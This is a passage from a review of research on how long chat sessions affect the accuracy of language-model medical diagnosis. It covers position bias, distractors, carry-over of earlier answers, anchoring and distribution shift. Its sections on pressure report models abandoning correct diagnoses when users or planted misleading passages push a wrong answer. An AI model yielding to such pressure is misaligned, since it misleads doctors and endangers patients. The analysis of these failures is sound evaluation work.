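| Gemini 2.0 | Blank spaces | 81.9% | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.9 |

When the padding was masked, only the distance between evidence and question changed, so position encoding is the most plausible cause of the losses. Dilution can't explain them, because masked tokens receive no attention weight. Du and colleagues also link their results to earlier work that attributes such losses to a position bias from training.

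The two closed models lost far less. At 700 tokens per case, 30,000 tokens is about 43 patients, so on these figures length alone would lower a strong model's accuracy by a few points at most over a morning. Results on other tasks were mixed. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points at 30,000 tokens and Gemini gained 6.2. The study also tested a Claude model, but those figures look unreliable because the results for two different tasks are identical and the MMLU score at 30,000 tokens works out to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

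In all of these runs, the padding stood between the evidence and the question. In a doctor's session, the other material comes first, and the case and question follow together at the end. Du and colleagues also tested this layout by putting blank spaces before the whole problem. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The evidence was as close to the question as in a short prompt, so dilution by the blank tokens is a more plausible cause than distance. Of the length experiments, this one most closely matches a session, but it covers only two small models.

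Du and colleagues restored most of the accuracy that Mistral lost on a long input by shortening that input. Mistral's score on mathematics problems fell from 70.6% to 35.5% when the input included 26,250 tokens of essays. It rose to 66.7% when the model recited the relevant text and solved the problem from the recitation alone, which the researchers compare to starting a new chat. GPT-4o had less accuracy to regain, and the same method raised its score by at most about four points on a separate test with long collections of documents.

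### Instructions from the start of the session

A doctor may open a session with standing instructions, for example to list three diagnoses and always mention the most dangerous one. By the fortieth patient, the rest of the session separates these instructions from the current question. Du and colleagues' main experiment used the same layout, and small models could recite the early text perfectly but made poorer use of it. If the same is true of instructions, a chatbot that correctly repeats its rules when asked may still not be applying them.

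In Javan and colleagues' spine-report study, performance recovered after a reminder, which fits this explanation, though truncation could have caused the same decline. The U-shaped attention pattern is some evidence against it, because text at the beginning should be easier to use than text in the middle. Fading instructions are a plausible cause of decline in long sessions, but neither study measured their effect on a series of diagnoses.

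### Other patients as distractors

Blank padding is easier for a model to handle than the earlier text in a real session, which is about other patients with similar complaints and laboratory values. Chroma distinguishes between irrelevant content, which is unrelated to the question, and distractors, which are on the same topic but don't answer it. In one test, it placed a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate in a long text and asked what the advice was. The distractors were similar sentences, such as one about the best advice from a college professor.

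One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The effect grew as the input got longer. When the models failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A session with several chest-pain patients contains many such distractors. For example, it may include five troponin results, of which only the last belongs to the current patient.

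Chroma also found that all 18 models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Shuffling leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so simple dilution can't account for the difference. The company doesn't explain this result or the other declines.

A further test used 306 questions about a user's earlier chats. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering raised scores with both versions but did not close the gap. The gap probably overstates the risk to the last patient in a session, because the models had to search the whole history for the answer, while the doctor's current case is at the end of the input. Chroma sells a database for retrieving short passages, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs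 work badly. It published its code, so others can check the results.

In its simplest test, models had to copy a text of up to 10,000 words that were all the same except one. Every model became less accurate as the text got longer. Qwen3-8B, one of the models whose large batches failed in Klang and colleagues' study, began to write unrelated sentences at around 5,000 words. Copying requires no medical knowledge, so a long output, such as the answers to a single-prompt batch, can apparently go wrong even when each answer is easy.

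It is harder to tell whether distraction lowered accuracy in *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on medical questions with increasing numbers of plausible wrong options. On MedQA, Qwen-2.5-72B lost 7 points when the number of wrong options rose from one to two, and 4 more when it rose to three. The much smaller 1.5B version lost 14 points and then 7. Extra options also make a lucky guess less likely. The chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/4, a loss of 17 points followed by 8, so guessing alone would also make the second loss about half the first. On harder cases from a medical journal, the 72B model lost 10 points and then 7, a larger second loss relative to the first than guessing would predict. Even in those cases, the competing information was answer options for one patient, and the inputs were short.

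### Full context windows before radiology questions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct medical evidence on long inputs in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 open models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form, most of them about a diagnosis. The question always came last, and the researchers varied what came before it. In some runs, they supplied material retrieved from the reference site Radiopaedia, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They also counted high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement.

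| Text before the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Clean evidence (about 34 words) | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Clean evidence and one distracting sentence (about 49 words) | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Top ten retrieved passages | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Context window filled with retrieved passages | 74.0% | 10.6% |

The 20-point gap between clean evidence and a full window doesn't measure the effect of length, because a radiologist who knew the correct answer wrote the clean evidence to explain why it was correct. Wind and colleagues present the accuracy with clean evidence as an upper limit that no real system would reach.

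Compared with adding no text, filling the whole window changed average accuracy by only half a point. In a supplementary analysis of 32 of the models, accuracy was 73.2% with a full window and 74.0% with no added text. A large amount of radiology text before the question therefore did almost no net harm. The added length may still have lowered accuracy, with useful passages making up for the loss. Adding the top ten passages raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and filling the window removed most of that gain, but with 200 questions a two-point difference could easily be chance.

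The length of a "full" input also varied widely between models. Their windows ranged from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the researchers reserved about 7,100 for the question, the answer and a safety margin. That left about 1,000 tokens for passages in the two models with the smallest windows and about 250,000 in those with the largest. The average therefore mixes short inputs with extremely long ones.

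Wind and colleagues tested models with between 0.5 and 685 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They compared accuracy by model size only without added text and with clean evidence. Average accuracy differed by about 18 points between model families without evidence, but all families scored between 90.4% and 97.0% with it. They didn't make this comparison for full context windows, so the results don't show whether larger models lose less accuracy on long inputs.

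The result for the single distracting sentence may be more relevant to sessions. The sentence added about 15 words and left the correct answer unchanged, yet accuracy fell by 1.6 points and high-risk errors rose by about a third. The addition was too short for length to explain these changes. Together with Chroma's results, this suggests that a few misleading facts near the current case could cause more errors than thousands of tokens of harmless text. Applying this to sessions is still an inference, because Wind and colleagues added reference material and explanations rather than other patients' cases and the model's earlier answers to them.

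### How much of the problem remains

The closed models in these length experiments are now old. The newest closed models Chroma tested were from the GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 generations of mid-2025. Wind and colleagues included open models from as late as April 2026 but no closed ones. These experiments therefore can't provide a current figure for the chatbots doctors are most likely to use.

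The problem appears to persist. Anthropic's warning about long inputs also applies to its models with million-token windows, and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (July 2026) still treats dispersion as an obstacle at that scale. New designs may reduce it, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, which examines the open model Kimi K3, argues that researchers need to measure such improvements at lengths up to the full advertised window.

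## How do earlier cases and answers influence the next diagnosis?

A real session, unlike blank padding, consists of cases followed by diagnoses, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their input. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which a model picks up how to do a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Developers use it on purpose. For example, if they put three sample cases with one-line diagnoses before the real case, the model will usually answer in one line too.

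In a long session, earlier cases and answers can influence the next diagnosis without anyone intending it. By the fortieth patient, the input contains 39 cases paired with answers, in the same form as a set of worked examples. Attention is a plausible mechanism for this influence. When the model is about to name a diagnosis, the positions where it named earlier ones may closely match its query and so receive large attention weights.

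A model could carry over a layout, a diagnosis, an answer letter or a mistake from earlier cases to the next one. A consistent layout is usually helpful, but repeated answers are riskier. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, favoured answers that were common among the examples in its prompt and answers that came near the end of them. Similarly, several correct answers of "B" in a row on a multiple-choice test could push the model's next answer toward B. The paper's tasks were not medical, and current models may be much less prone to this bias.

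Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, define what it would mean for the history to have no effect. If u is the current message, h the earlier conversation and r a possible reply, then

P(r | u, h) = P(r | u).

If the history had no influence, every reply would be exactly as likely with it as without it. This is nearly the right ideal for unrelated patients, but standing instructions are part of the history and should affect the reply. Earlier diagnoses can also be informative, because the twelfth patient with a cough and fever during a flu outbreak probably has flu.

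### A run of the same diagnosis

Boostani, Zouboulis and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis*, tested three chatbots on 772 images of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, and of lesions that resemble it. In a short pilot before the main study, they checked whether ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 would repeat earlier diagnoses, using some series of lesions with the same diagnosis and some with mixed diagnoses. After about 10 to 12 lesions with the same diagnosis, Gemini tended to repeat its previous answer. ChatGPT and Claude showed no obvious, consistent tendency to do so in series of up to 12.

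This is direct but limited medical evidence that one patient's diagnosis can influence the next patient's. The paper gives no counts for the pilot, so the size of the effect is unknown. An accurate model would also repeat its answer during such a run, so copying can be detected only when the next lesion is different or the previous answer was wrong. The clean results for ChatGPT and Claude are also weak evidence. If copying caused an error in one case out of ten, a series of 12 would contain no such error 28% of the time (0.9¹² = 0.28). The main study can't resolve the question because the researchers restarted the chat every five lesions.

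A long run of carcinomas could affect the next diagnosis. Suppose an image favours a harmless mole over a carcinoma by 4 to 1. If the two are equally common, the chance of carcinoma is 20%. But suppose the reader of the image estimates how common carcinoma is from the session itself. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n carcinomas in a row, the odds that the next lesion is a carcinoma are n + 1 to 1 before anyone looks at it. The reader then multiplies these odds by the image's 1-to-4 evidence for carcinoma.

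| Carcinomas in a row before this lesion | Chance of carcinoma if the image favours a mole 4 to 1 | Chance if it favours a mole 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 60% | 23% |
| 11 | 75% | 38% |

After 11 carcinomas, the reader calls the lesion a carcinoma even though the image suggests it isn't one. This would be sound reasoning in a clinic where nearly every patient has a carcinoma, but a mistake if someone had sorted the images by diagnosis. The calculation is only an illustration, and the pilot doesn't show whether Gemini does anything like it.

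Gemini got the least information from the images in the main study, which is consistent with carry-over from earlier answers. On ordinary photographs, it was only 1.3 times as likely to answer "basal cell carcinoma" for a real case as for a lookalike, compared with 3.1 times for Claude and 5.5 times for ChatGPT-5. Strong evidence from the image protects against the effect of the run, as the last column shows, but a model that reads an image poorly has little evidence to counter the pattern of earlier answers. If this is the explanation, carry-over should be worst in the hardest cases, where the current patient's findings give the least guidance.

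### A change of task

Gupta and colleagues gave four models a series of exchanges on one task and then a question from a different task. The next table shows how much six earlier exchanges changed accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions, as a percentage of the accuracy with no history.

| Earlier exchanges | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | +16% ± 6 | 0% ± 3 | −1% ± 15 | +33% ± 12 |
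| News summaries | −10% ± 11 | −8% ± 5 | −19% ± 1 | −23% ± 7 |
| Ratings of film reviews | +2% ± 4 | −9% ± 3 | −13% ± 5 | +12% ± 6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14% ± 12 | −8% ± 3 | −12% ± 4 | −8% ± 6 |

After a change of task, accuracy fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, though some of the margins of error are as large as the effect. When the last task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the change made little difference to accuracy (−5% to +3%). Gupta and colleagues could not explain the pattern well. The length of the earlier replies did not predict the loss, and how much the two tasks differed predicted it only weakly.

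They also measured sensitivity to the history without using correct answers. They took the reply r* that a model gives in an empty chat and calculated how much less likely the history makes it:

τ = average of log [ P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h) ].

A τ of zero means the history has no effect on that reply. For Llama-2, moving from film reviews to algebra gave a τ of 9.91, which made the original reply about 20,000 times less likely (e^9.91), yet accuracy fell by only 13%. For Mistral, the same move gave a τ of 0.83, which made the original reply about 2.3 times less likely, and accuracy rose. The history can therefore change a reply's wording greatly but its correctness much less, and can even improve correctness.

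When a doctor asks about a series of unrelated patients, the task stays the same and only the patient changes, so this is not a change of task in this sense. A change of task would occur if the doctor spent an hour drafting letters in a chat and then asked it for a diagnosis. The closest match to a series of patients is the first row of the table, where the history raised accuracy or made little difference. This result favours long sessions, but Gupta and colleagues filled the history with correct reference answers, while a doctor's session contains the model's own answers, some of them wrong. The experiments are also old, and six exchanges is a short history.

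### Mistakes in the history

If models learn from correct examples in their input, they may also learn from incorrect ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a simple bookkeeping task, in which a model had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. They gave the model all the knowledge it needed and inserted wrong answers into the history. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made later, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models also showed this effect, but reasoning before answering reduced it considerably.

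None of the medical studies described here includes a comparable experiment. Each turn of the bookkeeping task also builds on the last, whereas one patient's diagnosis does not depend on the previous patient's. Self-conditioning could still lower accuracy across unrelated cases if a history full of poor answers makes another poor answer more likely. The effect may be small in most current chatbots because they can reason before answering.

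The medical evidence comes from follow-up questions about the same patient. In *ThReadMed-QA*, wrong answers were more likely after an earlier wrong answer. Self-conditioning could explain this, but so could some cases being harder than others.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Munnangi replaced the model's earlier replies with those of the physicians who had answered the patient on Reddit. If the model's own mistakes were lowering its scores, it should have scored higher with the physicians' replies in its history. The table gives average scores out of 100.

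| Model | First question | Third question, own earlier replies | Third question, physicians' earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Three of the five models did worse with the physicians' replies. Claude Haiku gained 3.6 points, about a seventh of its 25-point loss, and Gemini's gain was not significant. Munnangi attributes the loss that remains with the physicians' replies to harder questions. The remaining loss is 66% of the original loss for Gemini, or (51.3 − 45.6) / (51.3 − 42.6), 86% for Claude Haiku, and more than 150% for the other three.

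A share above 100% indicates that something else also changed. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words, and the models' averaged between 227 and 386. Replacing the models' answers with the physicians' removed a lot of text that the model might have used. It also filled the history with short replies, and in-context learning would lead the model to write short ones too. The scoring gave full marks only to answers that included every warning and next step in the physician's reply, so a short answer could easily lose points. If so, part of GPT-5's drop came from imitating the short replies, and the 156% overstates how much harder its later questions were.

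The main conclusion holds despite this objection. Accuracy still declines when a physician has written all the earlier answers, so the model's own errors cannot be the chief cause, though they may be a minor one for Claude Haiku. The test does not show how a history of forty other patients would affect accuracy, but it does remove what had looked like the best medical evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

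### Pressure to change an answer

Accuracy falls much further when someone in the conversation argues for a wrong answer. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five models the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set and then sent a follow-up message. In one follow-up, which resembles carry-over from an earlier case, they told the model that a similar-looking question earlier that day had a certain answer, always a wrong one, and asked it to check whether this applied. They also ran an older test that included a misleading remark about a recent case with the question itself.

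| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 91.2% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Remark about a recent case, with the question | 88.3% | 92.2% | 76.8% |
| Remark about a recent case, after the first answer | 34.0% | 87.2% | 77.5% |
| Neutral request to check assumptions, after the first answer | 69.6% | 91.8% | 84.9% |
| Misleading text presented as a search result, after the first answer | 13.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |

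Claude's fall from 91.2% to 34.0% seems to come mostly from reopening a settled answer, rather than from memory of an earlier case. Claude lost only three points when a similar remark came with the question, but it lost 22 points when the follow-up just told it to remove any assumptions and finalize its choice. MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost about as much whether the remark came with the question or after the answer. In a session of separate patients, the earlier cases come before the question and nobody reopens the answer, so the second row is a better guide than the third.

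The last row shows the largest losses, and it is close to a worst case because GPT-4.1 wrote the misleading passages to support the second most likely option, using medically accurate statements. Text about another patient would not normally support a particular wrong answer, though it might by accident if the two patients have similar complaints and different diseases. Manczak and colleagues also found that such passages reduced accuracy more on questions about patient care than on questions about basic science.

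In 85% of the combinations, several misleading messages in a row did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Sometimes a model recovered part of its accuracy at the next turn, so one bad turn does not always lead to further decline.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied milder pressure by splitting multiple-choice questions into steps. The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong one. If it chose correctly, the next message offered another wrong option and asked whether to keep the first answer or switch, and so on until no wrong options were left. An answer counted as correct only if the model kept it throughout.

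Like Cha and colleagues' count of fully correct cases, this score can only fall as turns are added, because one wrong choice is enough to fail. The meaningful comparison is therefore between the final score and the model's accuracy when it sees all the options at once. Guo and colleagues call the difference the conversation tax.

| Model | MedQA, all at once → step by step | Cases from JAMA journals, all at once → step by step |
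|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% → 89.8% | 78.5% → 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% → 80.0% | 69.2% → 52.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 72.4% → 70.8% | 61.3% → 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1 (70B) | 73.6% → 56.3% | 67.2% → 37.8% |
| Qwen-3 (32B) | 70.2% → 5.9% | 60.7% → 12.8% |

GPT-5.2, the newest model, lost almost no accuracy. It got three to ten fewer questions right out of 400 on the two sets in the table and a third from Indian entrance exams.

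The large losses for Qwen-3 look like a technical failure. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions all ended at about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. Tossing a coin at each turn would give 6.25% after four turns and 12.5% after three, so these models' answers probably did not depend on the content of the options. The average loss on MedQA is 16.4 points across all 17 models and 7.6 without these three.

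Models found it harder to keep rejecting wrong answers when no right one was available. The researchers removed the correct option and added "none of the above". GPT-5.2 stuck to this through every suggestion in 69.5% of MedQA questions, but in only 49.0% of the journal cases. GPT-4o managed 41.0% and 19.2%. (The published losses for this task start from the models' accuracy on the ordinary questions, so they are not a reliable measure of how much the conversation added.)

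Guo and colleagues describe many models as switching blindly, accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. That description fits the three Qwen-3 models and a few very small ones, but not GPT-5.2, which accepted 93.1% of correct suggestions on MedQA and 4.2% of wrong ones. Even GPT-4o was far more likely to accept a correct suggestion than a wrong one.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) compared dialogue with and without pressure from the patient. Six models diagnosed the MedQA cases in three ways: from a single message, in an ordinary conversation with a simulated patient, and in a conversation with a patient who was attached to a wrong diagnosis. For every model, accuracy in ordinary conversation stayed within six percentage points of the single-message figure. With the biased patient, it fell by about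 7 to 39 points.

With 1,273 cases, chance would rarely produce a six-point gap, so the dialogue itself may have lowered some models' accuracy. But what the patient argued for mattered much more than whether there was a conversation. Exam questions may also make models look more suggestible than they are in use. Munnangi cites a 2026 preprint by Stanwyck and colleagues on this point, *Boards-style benchmarks overestimate prior-chat bias in large language models*.

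### Cases told in stages

A model can also go wrong in a long conversation because it answers before it has the whole case. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for non-medical tasks, such as programming, into pieces and revealed them one at a time. Performance fell by 39% on average. Most of the loss disappeared when the models received the same pieces in one message. The models tended to fill gaps with early assumptions, offer a full answer too soon and then build on it.

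Doctors call this error anchoring, which means holding on to a first impression when new findings should change it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models for it on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, the model had to request test results one at a time and then commit to a diagnosis.

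The share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 48.7% in the first round to 41.6% in the third. Of 323 first diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct at the end. Braitsch and colleagues describe this as pronounced anchoring and conclude that early errors are far harder to recover from.

The researchers' data support a weaker claim. In the third round, 58.4% of all diagnoses were not fully correct. If the first diagnosis had no influence on the last, about 189 of the 323 would still not have been fully correct at the end. Differences in difficulty could account for the excess of 23 cases. None of the 30 models that first diagnosed one transformed leukaemia correctly did worse on it later, while 26 of 29 did worse on a relapsed leukaemia. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found errors of any kind in only 8.8% of the evaluations.

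Initially correct diagnoses lost marks for a different reason. Of these 307 diagnoses, 156 were no longer fully correct in the third round, mostly because full marks now required the exact molecular subtype. In one case, the models correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone-marrow disorder to acute leukaemia as the disease progressed, which is the opposite of anchoring, but got only partial credit because they left out part of the classification.

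Missing information probably explains much of the rest. The models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round and 1.8 in the third, when they obtained only 26% of the available results. Models that gathered more of the available information were more accurate overall (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the growing history, which could pass 10,000 tokens by the last round, may have led the models to make fewer requests. They did not test this by asking for the third-round diagnosis in a fresh session with a clean summary.

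Models varied in how often they corrected their initial errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

In Rao and colleagues' 29 staged cases, by contrast, nearly every model did best on the final diagnosis, when it had more findings and an easier question than at the start. In the blood-cancer test, the model had to request the findings, and the required diagnosis became more exact. The two studies are compatible because accuracy in both followed the findings the model had and the difficulty of the question. The number of earlier turns cannot explain results that move in opposite directions.

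### What transfers to unrelated patients

Earlier cases can make accuracy decline over a session only if their effect grows as the cases accumulate. Pressure from a user doesn't build up this way. A doctor who argues for a wrong diagnosis can mislead the model about the second patient as easily as about the fortieth, and the argument ends when the next case begins. The same is true of an incomplete case description. These are serious weaknesses in diagnosis support, but they would appear in a fresh session too. The conversation tax and the losses in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* therefore don't measure how far accuracy falls over a long session.

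Remarks about earlier patients, such as a doctor writing after case 12 that the rash turned out to be lymphoma, are a partial exception because they stay in the history. In the closest test, a remark about a recent case accompanied the question and lowered accuracy by less than one point for GPT-4.1, three for Claude Sonnet 4 and eight for MedGemma 27B. That remark pointed to a specific wrong answer to the question, so an ordinary correction to an unrelated case should do less harm, though a session could contain many of them.

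The finding that chatbots repeat earlier diagnoses applies directly to long diagnostic sessions, because the skin-lesion pilot used separate patients and the tendency appeared only after a long run of cases. However, this finding has the least data behind it, and two of the three chatbots did not show it. Self-conditioning on errors would also build up over a long run, but Sinha and colleagues measured it outside medicine, and Munnangi's replacement test found little sign of it within single medical conversations. Gupta and colleagues' results with examples from the same task even suggest that earlier cases may help, as long as the earlier answers are right.

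The order of the patients should therefore matter more than their number. A mixed clinic gives a model few long runs of the same diagnosis to copy, but forty moles in a row create a very strong pattern. If the next patient has melanoma, a model that answers "mole" every time could score 40 out of 41 while missing the only patient who needed urgent treatment.

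## In what sense is this a distribution shift?

A distribution shift occurs when the patients or inputs in use differ from those in the test, so a model's test score may no longer apply. Long sessions fit this description because researchers usually test diagnosis one case at a time. But the term also covers several other problems, and most of the shifts that researchers have measured in medicine are unrelated to earlier patients in a chat.

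### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be the information a model receives about a patient and y the correct diagnosis. The combinations of x and y, and their proportions, can differ between a test set and a clinic in three basic ways.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the chance of each diagnosis given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) gives the example of a model built with data from adults and then evaluated in children. The same findings may point to different diseases in a child than in an adult, so the paper uses a looser definition that also lets p(y|x) change.

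In label shift, the frequency of each disease, p(y), changes, but the findings that each disease produces, p(x|y), stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that learned to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. In January, the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but it is more common, so a doubtful shadow is now more likely to be pneumonia.

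In concept shift, the same findings come to mean something different. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, vaccination and new variants changed how a patient's symptoms and scans at admission related to disease severity. Label shift also changes p(y|x), but only because the frequency of each disease changes, so it is easier to correct.

Only some changes in a hospital harm a model. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a conventional model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. At another hospital, changes in how many D-dimer and BNP tests doctors ordered caused shifts, and the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk.

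### The input is more than the case

A tester measures accuracy on a case x alone. In a session, the software gives the model a pair (h, x), where h is the history of other patients' cases and answers. Let f(x) be the model's diagnosis in a fresh session and f(h, x) its diagnosis after the history. If the patients are unrelated, the correct diagnosis doesn't depend on h, so a reliable system should satisfy

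f(h, x) = f(x).

This is a covariate shift in the strict sense, because the input has changed but the right answer has not. Statisticians often correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to test cases that are more common in use than in the test. This shift is too extreme for that correction, because a test of single cases contains no inputs with a history to give more weight to. Reanalyzing single-case scores therefore cannot show how accurate a model is on the fortieth patient of a session.

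Long sessions differ from the published test, but not necessarily from the model's training data. Developers may have trained the model on many long conversations even though the test contained none. The test therefore doesn't show how accurate the model is in long sessions, but the shift alone doesn't imply that accuracy will fall.

The criterion is less strict than the one Gupta and colleagues used, which required every possible reply to stay exactly as likely. Here the wording may change as long as the diagnosis doesn't. The criterion also differs from accuracy. A model meets it even if it makes the same mistake with and without the history. If the history corrects five wrong diagnoses and spoils five right ones, accuracy stays the same, but the model fails the criterion because the earlier patients changed ten diagnoses.

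### When earlier patients are informative

The exception is a history that contains real information about which diseases are going around. Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a patient has a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5. If 2% of similar patients have the disease, the finding raises the odds from 2/98 to 10/98, a probability of about 9%. In an outbreak in which 20% have it, the same finding raises the odds from 20/80 to 100/80, a probability of about 56%.

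A model that ignored an outbreak described earlier in the session would be making a mistake, so the criterion needs a small change. With the history included, Bayes' rule becomes

p(y | h, x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y | h).

The history enters only through p(y|h), the local frequency of each disease. A doctor could state this frequency in one sentence, such as "one in five patients with a cough this week had confirmed flu". A fresh session that begins with this sentence should produce the same diagnosis as the long session, and any difference is unwanted carry-over.

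Confirmed results are much better evidence of an outbreak than the model's own earlier answers. Those answers come from findings already in the history, so they add no new information about how common the disease is.

Under label shift, it is possible to estimate how common a disease is from a model's answers, even when many of them are wrong. Lipton and colleagues prove this for a general case. As an illustration, suppose the pneumonia model detects half of all pneumonias and wrongly flags one healthy patient in 2,000. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, it flags about 0.1% of them. If it flags 5% in January, the true share q satisfies

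0.5q + 0.0005(1 − q) = 0.05,

which gives q ≈ 9.9%, almost twice the share the model flagged.

The calculation works only if the model's error rates stay the same, and the proof assumes that the model sees only the current patient. In a shared session, earlier answers can influence later ones. A cluster of flu diagnoses could then come from an outbreak or from the influence of earlier answers, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

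### The case mix of a test

By the same arithmetic, a model that adopts the disease frequencies of a test set would do well on the test but overdiagnose rare diseases in a clinic. Test authors include many rare and serious diseases to check whether a model can recognise them. If one in five test patients has a disease that affects one in fifty clinic patients, the model will put the chance at 56% when the true figure in the clinic is 9%.

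*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* shows how case mix can also distort a comparison of scores. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal films it found with the share of its alarms that were right, fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 in a hospital. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training set but only 27.9% of the hospital's films. If the system correctly classified about 84% of both abnormal and normal films in each setting, the change in mix alone would lower F1 to about 0.74. That would explain half of the fall without any loss of skill, assuming the development score came from films with the training set's mix. Many of the abnormal films the system missed showed rib or collarbone fractures, which made up only 0.46% of the training examples.

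A language model starts with an estimate of how common each disease is, probably based partly on how often the disease appears in its training text. Those frequencies are a poor guide to how common the disease is at a particular clinic in a particular week. *MoBayes* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 working alone did much worse on the rarest third of 49 diseases and attributed this to the training text. The paper's own system, which calculates probabilities from a table of diseases and symptoms, did about equally well on common and rare diseases, so the rare cases were not simply harder. *Counting Clues* (2025) reports that a simple program can match a language model on diagnosis questions by counting how often diseases and clinical terms appear together in large bodies of text.

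Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* that describing the setting can change a model's diagnoses. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the patient histories and figure legends of 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. Each case had its own session. One prompt gave no setting. Another correctly described the cases as a quiz in which rare diseases and unusual presentations were more likely. A third falsely placed the patient in a primary care clinic.

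| Setting in the prompt | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| Quiz (true) | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Primary care (false) | 52.8% | 59.9% |

Both changes in the last column were statistically significant. For the diagnosis listed first, the loss from the false setting was significant (p = 0.032), but the gain from the true description was not (p = 0.29). The true description therefore helped mainly by adding a rare disease to the list. In one case, the patient had actinomycosis, an uncommon bacterial infection, associated with an intrauterine device. Claude listed pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis and colorectal cancer when it was given no setting, but listed actinomycosis when it was given the quiz description.

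Fukushima and colleagues suggest that the model follows something like Bayes' rule. This is plausible, but the prompts differed in more than the expected frequency of diseases. The primary care version also gave the model a different role, and the word "quiz" could have helped it recall published cases from its training text, which the study could not rule out. The lower score in the primary care version is not really a fault, because a doctor who wrongly believed that these patients came from primary care would be right to favour common diseases.

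The study is out of date for current models, and it did not test sessions. However, it found that a few sentences about the setting moved accuracy by about five points in either direction. A chat full of puzzling journal cases might hint at the setting in a similar way without anyone describing it, and the model could then give the next ordinary patient an exotic diagnosis, though none of these studies tested this.

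### From examinations to practice

Current models score close to the maximum on some medical examinations. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing examination. But accuracy can still fall a great deal when the format of a question or the way information arrives changes.

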